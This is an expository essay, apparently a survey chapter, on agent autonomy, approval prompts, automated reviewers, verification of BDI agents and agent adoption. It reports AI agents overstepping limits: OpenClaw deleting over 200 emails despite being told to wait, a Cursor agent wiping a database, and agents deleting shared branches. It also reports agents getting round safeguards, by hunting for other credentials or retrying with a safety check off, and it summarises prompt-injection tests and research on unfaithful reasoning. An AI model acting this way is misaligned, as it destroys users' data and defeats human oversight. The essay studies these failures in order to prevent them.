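A `restore` constraint is weaker than a `dont-disturb` constraint. The agent may break the condition while it works but must restore it before it finishes. For example, an agent searching old mail may need to uncompress some files, and `restore(compressed(f))` requires it to compress them again afterwards. A direct order overrides a `restore` constraint but not a `dont-disturb` constraint.

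Both kinds start from the state of the world when the order is given. If a private file is already open to everyone, the agent doesn't have to close it, but it must not open any others. This also prevents `dont-disturb` constraints from contradicting each other, since an agent can satisfy all of them by doing nothing.

Harm is hard to define because someone has to think of each condition in advance, and some harms are a matter of degree. Weld and Etzioni gave the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs, and asked how many the agent should be allowed to break. A numerical score for every outcome could express such trade-offs, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knew everything relevant about the world, that only the agent changed it, and that every action had predictable effects.

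They considered having agents stop people from harming themselves, as computers already did with prompts such as "Do you really want to delete all your files?" They expected users to find this extremely annoying.

### An assistant for each researcher

The Electric Elves project put agents into an office where people moved around, changed their minds and didn't always answer questions. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes its use at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000. Each had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Between five and ten Fridays usually ran at once, day and night, along with two shared agents that matched people's capabilities and interests.

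A Friday could delay or cancel a meeting and notify the other attendees' Fridays, which told their users. It could bid in an auction that decided who would present at the next research meeting. It could also order lunch, track its user's location and post it on a web page. It contacted its user through a dialog box on their workstation, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone.

Friday often lacked the information to decide well. A GPS reading could show that someone was outside the building ten minutes before a meeting, but not whether they were on their way. The user knew, but an assistant that kept asking would have been more trouble than it saved. This is a problem of adjustable autonomy, the field's term for varying how much an agent decides for itself according to the situation.

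The first version of Friday learned from its users' answers. Whenever it had to make a decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests on the recorded facts. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action itself or ask.

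Early tests went well, but the team soon found that when the second tree's output was to ask the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. If the user never replied, colleagues who had arrived for a meeting were left waiting too. The team therefore added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

### Four failures

This improved matters, but serious mistakes followed once the team left the system running around the clock.

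Milind Tambe's Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Its decision trees did not account for how much worse it would be to wrongly cancel this meeting than a chat with a colleague.

David Pynadath's Friday agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. It had asked him what to do, and when he didn't answer within five minutes, it decided for itself. The agent had learned to leave this kind of decision to a person, but the time limit made it act anyway.

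Another Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and any one of the delays might have been sensible. But it ignored the nuisance to the other attendees and didn't plan far enough ahead to choose a single longer delay, which would have been better.

Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give. The agent had learned too broad a rule from a few examples, and it applied the rule when he didn't answer in time.

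In theory, more training could have taught the trees to handle all these cases, but Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount of data.

The system also exposed private information when it was working as intended. The web page of locations saved people from hunting for their colleagues, but users felt they had less privacy when an agent continually tracked them and published where they were. They also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later look at what went wrong, discusses privacy and office social norms alongside adjustable autonomy.

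### Acting, asking and buying time

Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with a method that plans several steps ahead. Friday can make a decision itself, ask the user, or gain time, for instance by delaying the meeting. It can combine these steps in whatever sequence suits the situation, whereas the old system always asked, waited five minutes and then acted.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the choice works. Suppose the user's decisions are worth 50 points on average and Friday's only 15, because Friday is more likely to be wrong. Interrupting the user subtracts 2 points. The user is at their desk and has a 60% chance of replying within five minutes.

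- If Friday acts at once, the expected value is 15.
- If it asks and then acts if there is no reply, the value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 15 − 2 = 34.
- If there is no reply, it could instead delay the meeting, at a cost of 5 points, to give the user another five minutes. From that point the expected value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 15 − 5 = 31. The whole sequence is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 31 − 2 = 40.4.

Adding a delay is the best choice here. But if the user is away and has only a 10% chance of replying in each five minutes, acting at once is worth 15 and asking and then acting is worth 16.5. Adding a delay lowers the value to 15.15, because the delay loses more value than the small chance of a reply adds.

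Scerri and colleagues calculated such values for the real system. They assumed that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a Palm. The penalty for keeping people waiting grew exponentially.

| Situation | Act | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
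| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | About −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | About −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming exponential growth and aren't realistic estimates of damage. The useful result is that no single sequence was best in every case. When the meeting was large and the user was away, asking first was no better than acting immediately.

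Friday itself used a fuller calculation called a Markov decision process. The designers list the situations an agent may be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each outcome, and how good or bad each outcome is. An algorithm then works out the best action for every situation, taking later steps into account. One meeting had about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left and the user's location.

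This addressed each of the failures. Wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before doing it. When its judgement was poor and the user hadn't replied, it could delay the meeting rather than guess. The penalty for delaying the same meeting rose each time, and for the fourth delay it was so large that the agent would never choose it.

### What the new method still got wrong

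Scerri and colleagues report that the Fridays never repeated the four failures after the change. A number of people began using them daily only after that. Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those delays without asking. This is good evidence that the repair worked in one office, although the people reporting it built the system and were among its users.

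The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. People also adapted to the software, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

The method also depended on numbers that the designers had to supply, such as how heavily to weigh a colleague's wasted time. In tests, small changes around the chosen values made little difference, but at other values a small change could alter the agent's behaviour sharply. The method also assumed that a user who replied was always right.

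These numbers didn't always have an obvious effect. As the designers raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday first asked the user more often and then less often. It could safely decide alone when the penalty was low, and safely leave the meeting where it was when the penalty was very high.

The team had also used a Markov decision process to decide when to close the auctions for presenters, but it wasn't necessary there. The stakes were much the same in every auction, so three lines of code that asked and then acted could replace it. In a test on past auctions, the short version closed them within a few hours of the original.

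### Fixed rules that users could add

Some users knew things about themselves that the designers' numbers didn't include, so the team gave them a form for adding fixed constraints. A user could forbid Friday from taking an action or entering a situation, or require it to do so. Some users forbade it from moving meetings to lunchtime. Someone who always answered questions at their desk could specify that when they were in their office at the time of a meeting, Friday could do nothing but ask.

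The algorithm then found the best behaviour that obeyed these rules. It also kept Friday from taking any step that might lead to a situation where the rules forbade every action. Like `dont-disturb`, the constraints applied however useful the forbidden action looked.

The constraints couldn't replace the rest of the method. Combining all the users' rules gave ten different constraints, and no single user was able or willing to write ten constraints alone. Together they ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations for a meeting but still left Friday with many choices.

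### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Coding agents were more cautious at first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked for approval before every file change and every command. Developers couldn't give it a large job and walk away, so some turned the prompts off.

The Electric Elves team worried that users wouldn't answer. Users of Claude Code do answer, but they approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and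 about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and that decline suggests that each extra question makes the next one less useful. Scerri and colleagues had counted the interruption as a drawback of asking, but assumed that the answer would be right.

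Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. People may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the rate doesn't measure attention alone. Still, one question about a plan seems to get more thought than fifty questions about individual commands.

By June 2026, nearly half of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules were much broader than they looked. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows the agent to do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off entirely.

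People who stop approving each step may still supervise. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, Blockchain News reported. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

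### An inbox and a database

Interrupting an agent works only if the person can do it in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

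Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the runtime replaces the older part with a summary. During compaction, the agent lost the instruction to wait. The reports rest largely on Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* is more cautious and says the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails despite commands to stop.

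Two months later, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. Even someone watching the screen would have had little chance to understand the command and stop it.

Anthropic keeps a log of such behaviour by agents inside the company, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some examples. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a database in live use. These mistakes happen even to people who know the technology well, but the published examples don't show how often.

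### Automatic review, sandboxes and undo

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default run in what Anthropic calls auto mode on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over the decisions again.

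Auto mode has rough equivalents of both of Weld and Etzioni's constraints. It blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even when the user asks for them. To do them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Edits to files inside the project usually go ahead without review, because version control lets people reverse them. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the reviewer also gets a report of what would be lost.

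Weld and Etzioni's planner had an exact description of what each action would do, whereas the reviewer has to judge this for itself. In the study with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. They are good evidence for using auto mode instead of approval prompts that people barely read, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes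 changes to live systems themselves.

A sandbox instead runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment where they can't reach anything valuable. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular command. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. So a sandbox is a poor fit for an email assistant, which needs access to the real inbox.

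Narrower permissions would have suited Yue's case better. She wanted suggestions, so the agent needed only to read her mail. If the runtime had given it no tool for deleting, it could not have deleted her mail even after losing the instruction. An assistant that needs to tidy an inbox could archive messages, which is easy to reverse.

Weld and Etzioni thought most actions in software were reversible, and builders can make more of them reversible. But no one can reliably take back a password after an agent has published it, and a backup helps only if the agent can't delete the backup too.

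### Old causes and new ones

Tambe's Friday overgeneralised from a few examples when it handled the director's meeting, and LLM systems still make this kind of mistake. Anthropic found that when its reviewer missed a dangerous action, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one, or take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. People also overgeneralise about agents. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox were weak evidence of how an agent would behave on a large one, especially if the small one never filled the context window.

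Friday also treated five minutes of silence as permission to act. LLM agents more often act on a vague request that doesn't mention the dangerous step. Under auto mode's rule, an action is unauthorised until the user authorises it. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches the limit on blocked actions, it stops completely, because nobody is there to ask. This is safer than Friday's time limit but can waste a night's work. Scerri and colleagues' idea of buying time would help here, because an agent could leave the risky step for the morning and continue with parts of the job that don't depend on it.

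Agents also still overlook how their actions inconvenience or harm other people. The Friday that delayed a meeting almost 50 times inconvenienced everyone else invited. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another, Claude tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode blocked the commands.

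Other causes are new. Friday chose from a short list of actions that its designers had written, so cancelling a meeting was about the worst thing it could do to a schedule. An agent that can run any command can find its own way around an obstacle. One of Anthropic's agents hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Another found that a safety check had failed and tried again with the check turned off.

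LLM agents can also mistake text they read for instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants a command in a web page or file for the agent to find. Trajectory Labs tested this for Anthropic with 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attempt succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer. The newer Claude models resisted almost all the attacks even without the reviewer, so auto mode explains only part of the result.

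The loss of Yue's instruction is another new kind of failure. The instruction was a sentence in a conversation, and the runtime dropped it when shortening that conversation. When a user of Electric Elves forbade an action, the rule became part of the calculation that chose Friday's behaviour, so later events couldn't erase it. A runtime could store "wait for approval before deleting" outside the conversation and check it each time the agent tried to delete something.

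## Verified agent programs and the question of why an agent acted

A runtime that checks a stored rule before every deletion can stop an agent just before it breaks the rule. Researchers who built BDI agents for satellites, rescue robots and cars wanted evidence about an agent's behavior before running it. They could get some of it because the agent's beliefs and goals were data that other software could read. The same data let a programmer ask afterwards why the agent had done something, and get an answer taken from the run itself. An LLM agent leaves a good record of its actions, but its reasons are much harder to establish.

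### Checking choices instead of consequences

Nobody can prove that a robot will never hurt anyone, because the proof would need a complete and correct description of the world around the robot. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out to prove something narrower: that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. In logic the change looks small:

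```
□ ¬bad            nothing bad ever happens
□ B_agent ¬bad    the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening
```

The symbol □ means "at all future moments" and B means "believes". The first line is about the world, while the second is about the agent's program, which has a limited number of choices that software can examine.

This fits the way engineers build such machines. A control system handles continuous quantities such as speed and heading, while the agent makes the occasional large decision, such as switching to another fuel line after a rupture. Another component turns measurements into beliefs. For example, it may reduce exact coordinates to whether the vehicle is roughly where it should be. Control engineers can analyse the control system with their own mathematics and leave the agent's decisions to a separate check. In many of these machines the agent replaces a pilot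 or operator, so the check also helps show whether it would decide as a person would, given the same sensor readings.

### How the checker searches

Testing runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while model checking searches every possible run for one that breaks a stated property.

Dennis and colleagues used a tool named Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). The BDI program runs in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter runs on a special Java virtual machine that can go back to an earlier point in a run and try a different continuation. All the interpreters that AJPF supports store beliefs, goals and intentions in the same data structures, so the tool can look them up at any point.

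AJPF therefore checks the program that engineers will install, rather than a simplified model that might differ from it. The search is typically much slower than checking a simplified model, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it happens before the agent is deployed and so doesn't slow the agent down.

Here is a property for a rescue robot:

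```
B found_human → ◇( B is_free ∨ I make_free )
```

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually (◇) it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. A program can test whether the robot intends something by checking that it has the goal and has selected a plan that could achieve it.

This search represents the world only as percepts. The engineers identify the percepts the agent's program can receive, and AJPF tries all combinations of them, including some that would never occur together. A property that passes every case holds whatever the sensors report. If one fails only because of an impossible combination, the engineers can add an assumption that rules it out, and anyone who relies on the proof can read that assumption.

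Engineers can check a system of several agents by checking each agent separately and combining the results by logical deduction. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies a similar idea to the parts of a single robot that inspects a series of locations. The agent that makes the high-level decisions has a contract stating what it guarantees to the rest of the robot, and AJPF checks the agent's program against those guarantees.

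### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In 2011 Webster and colleagues used model checking on an agent that controlled an unmanned aircraft. They wanted to show that it met the requirements for human pilots in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's Rules of the Air. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares this to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules.

The rules tell a pilot who meets another aircraft head-on to turn right, for example. In AJPF's notation, with A for an action the agent takes, a property for that rule could read:

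```
□( B head_on → ◇ A turn_right )
```

The main practical limit is the size of the search. Suppose an aircraft's agent receives ten yes-or-no percepts, such as whether another aircraft is ahead and whether air traffic control has given clearance. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at any moment, and 1,024³, or more than a billion, sequences over three moments. Many sequences lead to a state that the checker has already examined and can skip, but the number of states can still grow too large to search. This problem is known as state-space explosion, and because of it engineers have to choose carefully what to include.

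The proof also had limits. The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that formalising them all would have been impractical. Some passages have more than one reasonable interpretation, so somebody had to choose one before the checker could start. The logic specifies the order of events but not their timing, so "eventually turns right" would allow a turn that came too late. A proof about the agent's decisions also can't establish that the radar will detect the other aircraft or that the rudder will respond.

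### Six trillion ways to succeed

Testing is another way to gain confidence in an agent. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many tests it would take to cover every possible run. Their count includes failed runs and lets failures occur at every level of a larger program, whereas the earlier count of an agent's behaviours covered only successful runs of small examples.

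Suppose a goal has *j* plans, and each plan can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways. Counting the retries after a failed plan, the number of ways to achieve the goal is

successes = Σ *j*! / (*j* − *i*)! × *f*^(*i* − 1) × *s*, for *i* = 1 to *j*,

where *i* is the number of plans the agent tries. The first factor counts the orders in which it could try them, the second counts the ways the earlier ones could fail, and *s* counts the ways the last one could succeed. The goal fails only if every plan fails, which can happen in *j*! × *f*^*j* ways.

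One of their examples has two plans for every goal. Each plan at the bottom is a single action. Each plan above that has two subgoals, with an action before, between and after them. If each subgoal can succeed in *S* ways and fail in *F* ways, the plan can succeed in *S*² ways and fail in 1 + *F* + *S* + *SF* + *S*² ways, with one term for each of the five steps at which it could stop. Working upwards gives:

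| Part of the program | Ways to succeed | Ways to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom plan | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom goal | 4 | 2 |
| Middle plan | 16 | 31 |
| Middle goal | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top plan | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 6,332,669,231,104 | About 18.2 trillion |

This small program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures takes only 13 actions. At a million tests a second, covering every run would take more than nine months. If the agent gave up when a plan failed, there would be 128 ways to succeed and 614 ways to fail. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

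Turning off failure handling would make a BDI agent easier to test but remove much of the reason for using one. In a larger example, where each action had a 5% chance of failing, trying other plans when one failed reduced the chance of failing the top goal from 72% to less than 1%.

Real programs are less regular than this, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed a business workflow that the carmaker Daimler had built with BDI agents. The workflow had 57 goals and, on the most conservative assumption about its plans, about a trillion possible successful runs. Its developers had written that one of the big challenges was getting the context conditions right for all their test scenarios.

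An agent can also achieve its goal by doing something wrong. For example, a traffic agent might turn every light at a junction green. A tester therefore has to check what the agent did as well as whether it achieved its goal.

Covering every run is a very demanding standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) considers a weaker one, branch coverage, which requires the tests to take each branch of the program only once. By that standard, 141 tests are enough for the same 62-action program, while an ordinary program of that size, with a typical share of error-handling code, needs at most 122. This makes testing look much more manageable, but software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. It would catch a plan that never works but could easily miss one that goes wrong only after another plan has failed halfway and left a valve open.

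Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing a whole BDI system could not give assurance that it was correct. They noted that nobody can test surgeons or pilots in every situation either, and recommended precautions such as a second check or the equivalent of a co-pilot where mistakes could be serious.

### Why the agent reached for a second block

When a test reveals something odd, the programmer has to find the cause. In a BDI program, it may lie many steps back, in a condition that should have been false. In *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, Winikoff (2017) built a prototype that could trace such causes. The prototype adapted Ko and Myers's Whyline, a tool that answers "why?" questions about ordinary programs and that cut debugging time by a factor of eight in one evaluation.

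The example is the block-delivery agent whose faulty condition appeared earlier. It works in a simulated world called Blocks World for Teams, where four rooms contain a red, a blue, another blue and a yellow block. The agent has to deliver red, yellow and blue, in that order. The end of its run looks like this:

```
12  putDown           delivers the yellow block
13  gotoBlock(b3)     goes to a blue block
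14  pickUp
15  !deliver          takes on the delivery goal again
16  gotoBlock(b2)     goes to the other blue block
17  pickUp            fails, because it is holding b3
18  goto(dropzone)
19  putDown           delivers b3
```

The programmer starts by asking why the agent tried to pick something up at step 17. The tool shows that the agent took on the goal `deliver` at step 15 and chose a plan whose condition was true because block b2 was blue, blue was the next colour, and the agent was not holding b2. The plan above it in the library, which stops the agent when everything is delivered, didn't apply. The step before the pick-up had also succeeded.

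The programmer expected the agent to take b3 to the drop zone and asks why it didn't. The agent did take b3 there, at step 18, so the right plan exists and the question is why the wrong one came first.

The programmer therefore asks why the agent believed the wrong plan's condition at step 15. The tool points to step 12, when the agent put down the yellow block and blue became the next colour. The other two parts of the condition, that b2 was blue and that the agent wasn't holding it, were already true by then.

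The first of those is correct, so the programmer asks about the second. Since the run began, the agent has believed that it wasn't holding b2. That belief is true, but it is strange for the plan to depend on it when the agent's hand is full, and this leads the programmer to the mistake.

Each answer names a goal, a condition or an earlier step from the actual run. Winikoff defined an explanation as an earlier point where a different choice would have prevented the step, and the tool gives the nearest such point first. The programmer can keep asking why until the answer is the goal they gave the agent at the start.

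A test that checked only the final delivery would have missed this bug, because the agent recovered from the failed pick-up and delivered the right blocks. Winikoff had not yet tried the tool with users, and it could not handle several agents or several intentions at once. The example is also tiny, but the answers would be just as accurate in a longer run, because the interpreter actually chooses plans by testing these conditions.

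### Reasons that a model gives

The runtime of an LLM agent can log every tool call with its inputs and results, so finding out what the agent did at step 17 is as easy as in the blocks world. Someone can also ask the model why the agent did it, and the model will usually give a clear and plausible answer. But the model generates that answer afterward from the conversation, so it may be a good guess about the cause rather than a report of it.

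Dignum and Dignum give the example of an agent that has to arrange an appointment with a particular person, finds that the person isn't available, and books one with somebody else. If a BDI agent had done this, the programmer could look up its goal and see whether it specified the person or only a meeting. With an LLM agent, the log contains the instruction but no record of how the model interpreted it.

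Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence of why they acted than an explanation they produce later, but it can still leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Written reasoning is also no help when a model reaches a decision without writing any.

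Builders can look for the cause of an action without relying on the model's account. Winikoff's definition of an explanation suggests changing something earlier in the run and checking whether the action still happens. If an agent deleted a file after reading a certain email, the builder can remove the email from the record and run that step again. The test must be repeated many times because a model's output can vary even with the same prompt. It can also mislead when either of two emails would have been enough to prompt the deletion, since the agent would still delete the file if only one were removed. The BDI debugger had neither problem in the blocks world because it could read the conditions directly.

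### Checking each proposed action

Since builders can't prove in advance what a language model will choose, some check each choice before the runtime carries it out. Nowaczyk recommends that tools accept only requests in a fixed format, with defined types and limits, so that software can reject a bad request without interpreting it. Each request can also carry a unique token, so that if an agent sends the same payment request twice, the payment goes through only once.

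*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, whenever the agent proposes a bank transfer, a rule might check whether the recipient is on an approved list and prompt the user if not. Rules are structured like BDI plans, except that the language model proposes the action and the rule determines what happens to it.

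In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all the hazardous actions by agents controlling simulated robots. They also kept simulated self-driving cars within the traffic laws they covered. The checks took only milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code but kept the cars within the law in only five of eight scenarios. These are good results, but the rules were written with known dangers in mind, so the tests don't show how many dangers the rule-writers would overlook in a new setting.

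A runtime check recovers only part of what model checking offered. It can enforce a rule that something must never happen, because it runs before each action takes effect, but it can't ensure that the agent will eventually do something. For the rescue robot, a runtime check could block a dangerous movement but couldn't make the robot form the intention to free a trapped person.

### Small programs and faulty sensors

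The old proofs offered limited guarantees because they mostly covered small programs and their value in practice depended on accurate sensing. Winikoff and Cranefield wrote in 2014 that model checking of working agent programs was still limited to quite small systems. One of the earlier approaches they cited had left out failure handling, which accounts for most of the runs in their own analysis. Nobody had a proof for a BDI agent with a range close to that of a current coding agent.

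Dennis and colleagues proved properties that hold whatever the sensors report, so the proofs don't assume that the reports are true. Their accuracy matters when someone uses a proof to draw a conclusion about the world. For example, the rescue robot in the study marks a square as empty if it is in that square and has no belief that a person is there too. If its detector misses a survivor under the rubble, the robot marks the square as empty and may go on to conclude that the whole area is empty. It could do all this without violating any property proved about its decisions.

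This limit is serious, but it has a practical benefit. After an accident, investigators could ask separately whether the robot had a false belief or made a bad choice based on a true one. An LLM agent that looks at a screen and clicks a button may interpret the screen and choose the action in one pass through the model, which makes the question much harder to answer.

The size limit matters less if engineers verify only a small program between the language model and its tools. They could treat the model's proposals as Dennis and colleagues treated sensor readings, as inputs that might be anything, and prove that the program never lets a forbidden action through. For a rule such as "never delete a table without a backup", the program might need only a few beliefs and plans, which the old methods could easily verify. The proof would hold for any language model.

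Whether the deletion is safe would still depend on whether the program's belief that a backup exists is true. If the program records that belief because a backup command finished without an error, and the backup file turns out to be empty, it will still allow the deletion, just as the proof says it will. To prevent this, the engineers would have to make the program restore the backup to a separate location and compare it with the original before allowing the deletion.

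## Why industry did not adopt the agent platforms, and what reached LLM builders

By 2013, Dennis and colleagues could prove that a BDI program never deliberately chose something it believed to be unsafe, but few companies had BDI programs. Researchers still disagree about why so few adopted them, and about whether the people now building LLM agents learned anything from the older field or came up with the same ideas independently.

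### Doubts from inside the field

In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* (1999), Nwana and Ndumu reviewed the five years since "agent" had become a buzzword in the computing press, and they thought the field had made little progress. They worked at British Telecom's laboratories, where they had built an agent toolkit called ZEUS.

Nwana and Ndumu's test case was a software travel agent that arranges a trip from a town outside London to a city on the US East Coast. It has to find the airlines' and hotels' systems, exchange messages with them, and agree with them on what a "leg" of a journey is. It also has to get timetables out of old reservation databases, put together an itinerary, and watch for strikes and bad weather. They judged that researchers had good methods mainly for putting the itinerary together, and that many of those methods were known before 1994. Developers did most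 of the rest by hand, starting over for each application.

They could name hardly any multi-agent systems in real use. The OASIS project at Sydney airport had worked well in tests but ended after its trials, for reasons that included old software and politics. They were harshest about mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another while running. They wrote, admitting some exaggeration, that researchers had produced hundreds of experimental systems for building mobile agents but no clear application that needed one.

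In 2007 James Hendler, editor of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, asked in an editorial, "Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?" Peter McBurney and Michael Luck replied that agents were already in use in places such as steel plants. They also pointed out that the most suitable uses involved several organisations, such as companies along a supply chain automating their purchases from each other. The need for all those companies to agree to take part is a good reason for slow adoption between companies, but it doesn't explain why a single company building its own agents would avoid the agent languages.

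Opinion in the field was still divided a year later. Winikoff (2008), in *Future Directions for Agent-Based Software Engineering*, called recent industrial adoption "most encouraging". *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, a review from the same period, found strong industrial involvement but concluded that companies had left much of the technology's potential unused. By 2012, Winikoff had become much less optimistic after looking at the numbers.

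### Three attempts to count

The main figures come from three sources. Virginia and Frank Dignum ran an online survey of agent projects in 2008. Winikoff's *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (2012) reanalysed their results and added a count of conference papers. Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer published a larger survey in 2014. Logan's *An Agent Programming Manifesto* summarises all three.

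| Count | Sample | Use of agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Dignum and Dignum, 2008 | 25 responses | 10 projects used none; between 2 and 7 used one for BDI-style agents |
| Winikoff, 2012 | 17 full papers on applications, from AAMAS 2010 and 2012 | No sign of an agent programming language in any of them |
| Müller and Fischer, 2014 | 152 applications, 46 of them mature | About 10% of the mature ones clearly used a BDI platform |

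The 2008 survey is very small, and only two of its responses came from industry, probably because the Dignums had advertised it on an academic mailing list. Its range of two to seven is wide because five projects answered "Jade/Jadex". JADE carries messages between agents, while Jadex adds BDI reasoning, and nobody could tell which one these projects had used. No one reported using Jason, and 14 of the 25 projects had followed no agent methodology. Only two had led to a large-scale deployment. A survey like this could easily miss a company that used JACK and never spoke to academics. Still, few respondents used an agent language, even though readers of that mailing list were the people most likely to know those languages.

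Conference papers are also a poor guide to what companies do, since a company with a useful system has little reason to write a paper about it. Winikoff tried to measure industry's interest in the AAMAS conference from its sponsors and attendees. The number of companies among its 14 sponsors fell from seven in 2007 to none in 2012, but the fall began with the financial crisis, when companies had other reasons to save money. He also found company email addresses for only 14 of the 655 people registered in 2012, which is an undercount because companies in some countries don't use ".com". Logan adds that AAMAS is a large conference with few papers on agent programming, so companies might have stayed away even if they liked the languages.

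Müller and Fischer's survey is the best of the three. They invited nominations online, added applications from AAMAS papers, and wrote to the developers to check what had become of each one. They called an application mature if it was or had been in operational use. Companies and governments working alone had built 47 of the applications, 26 of them mature, while academics working alone had built 43, four of them mature. Every mature application that clearly used a BDI platform used JACK, a commercial product.

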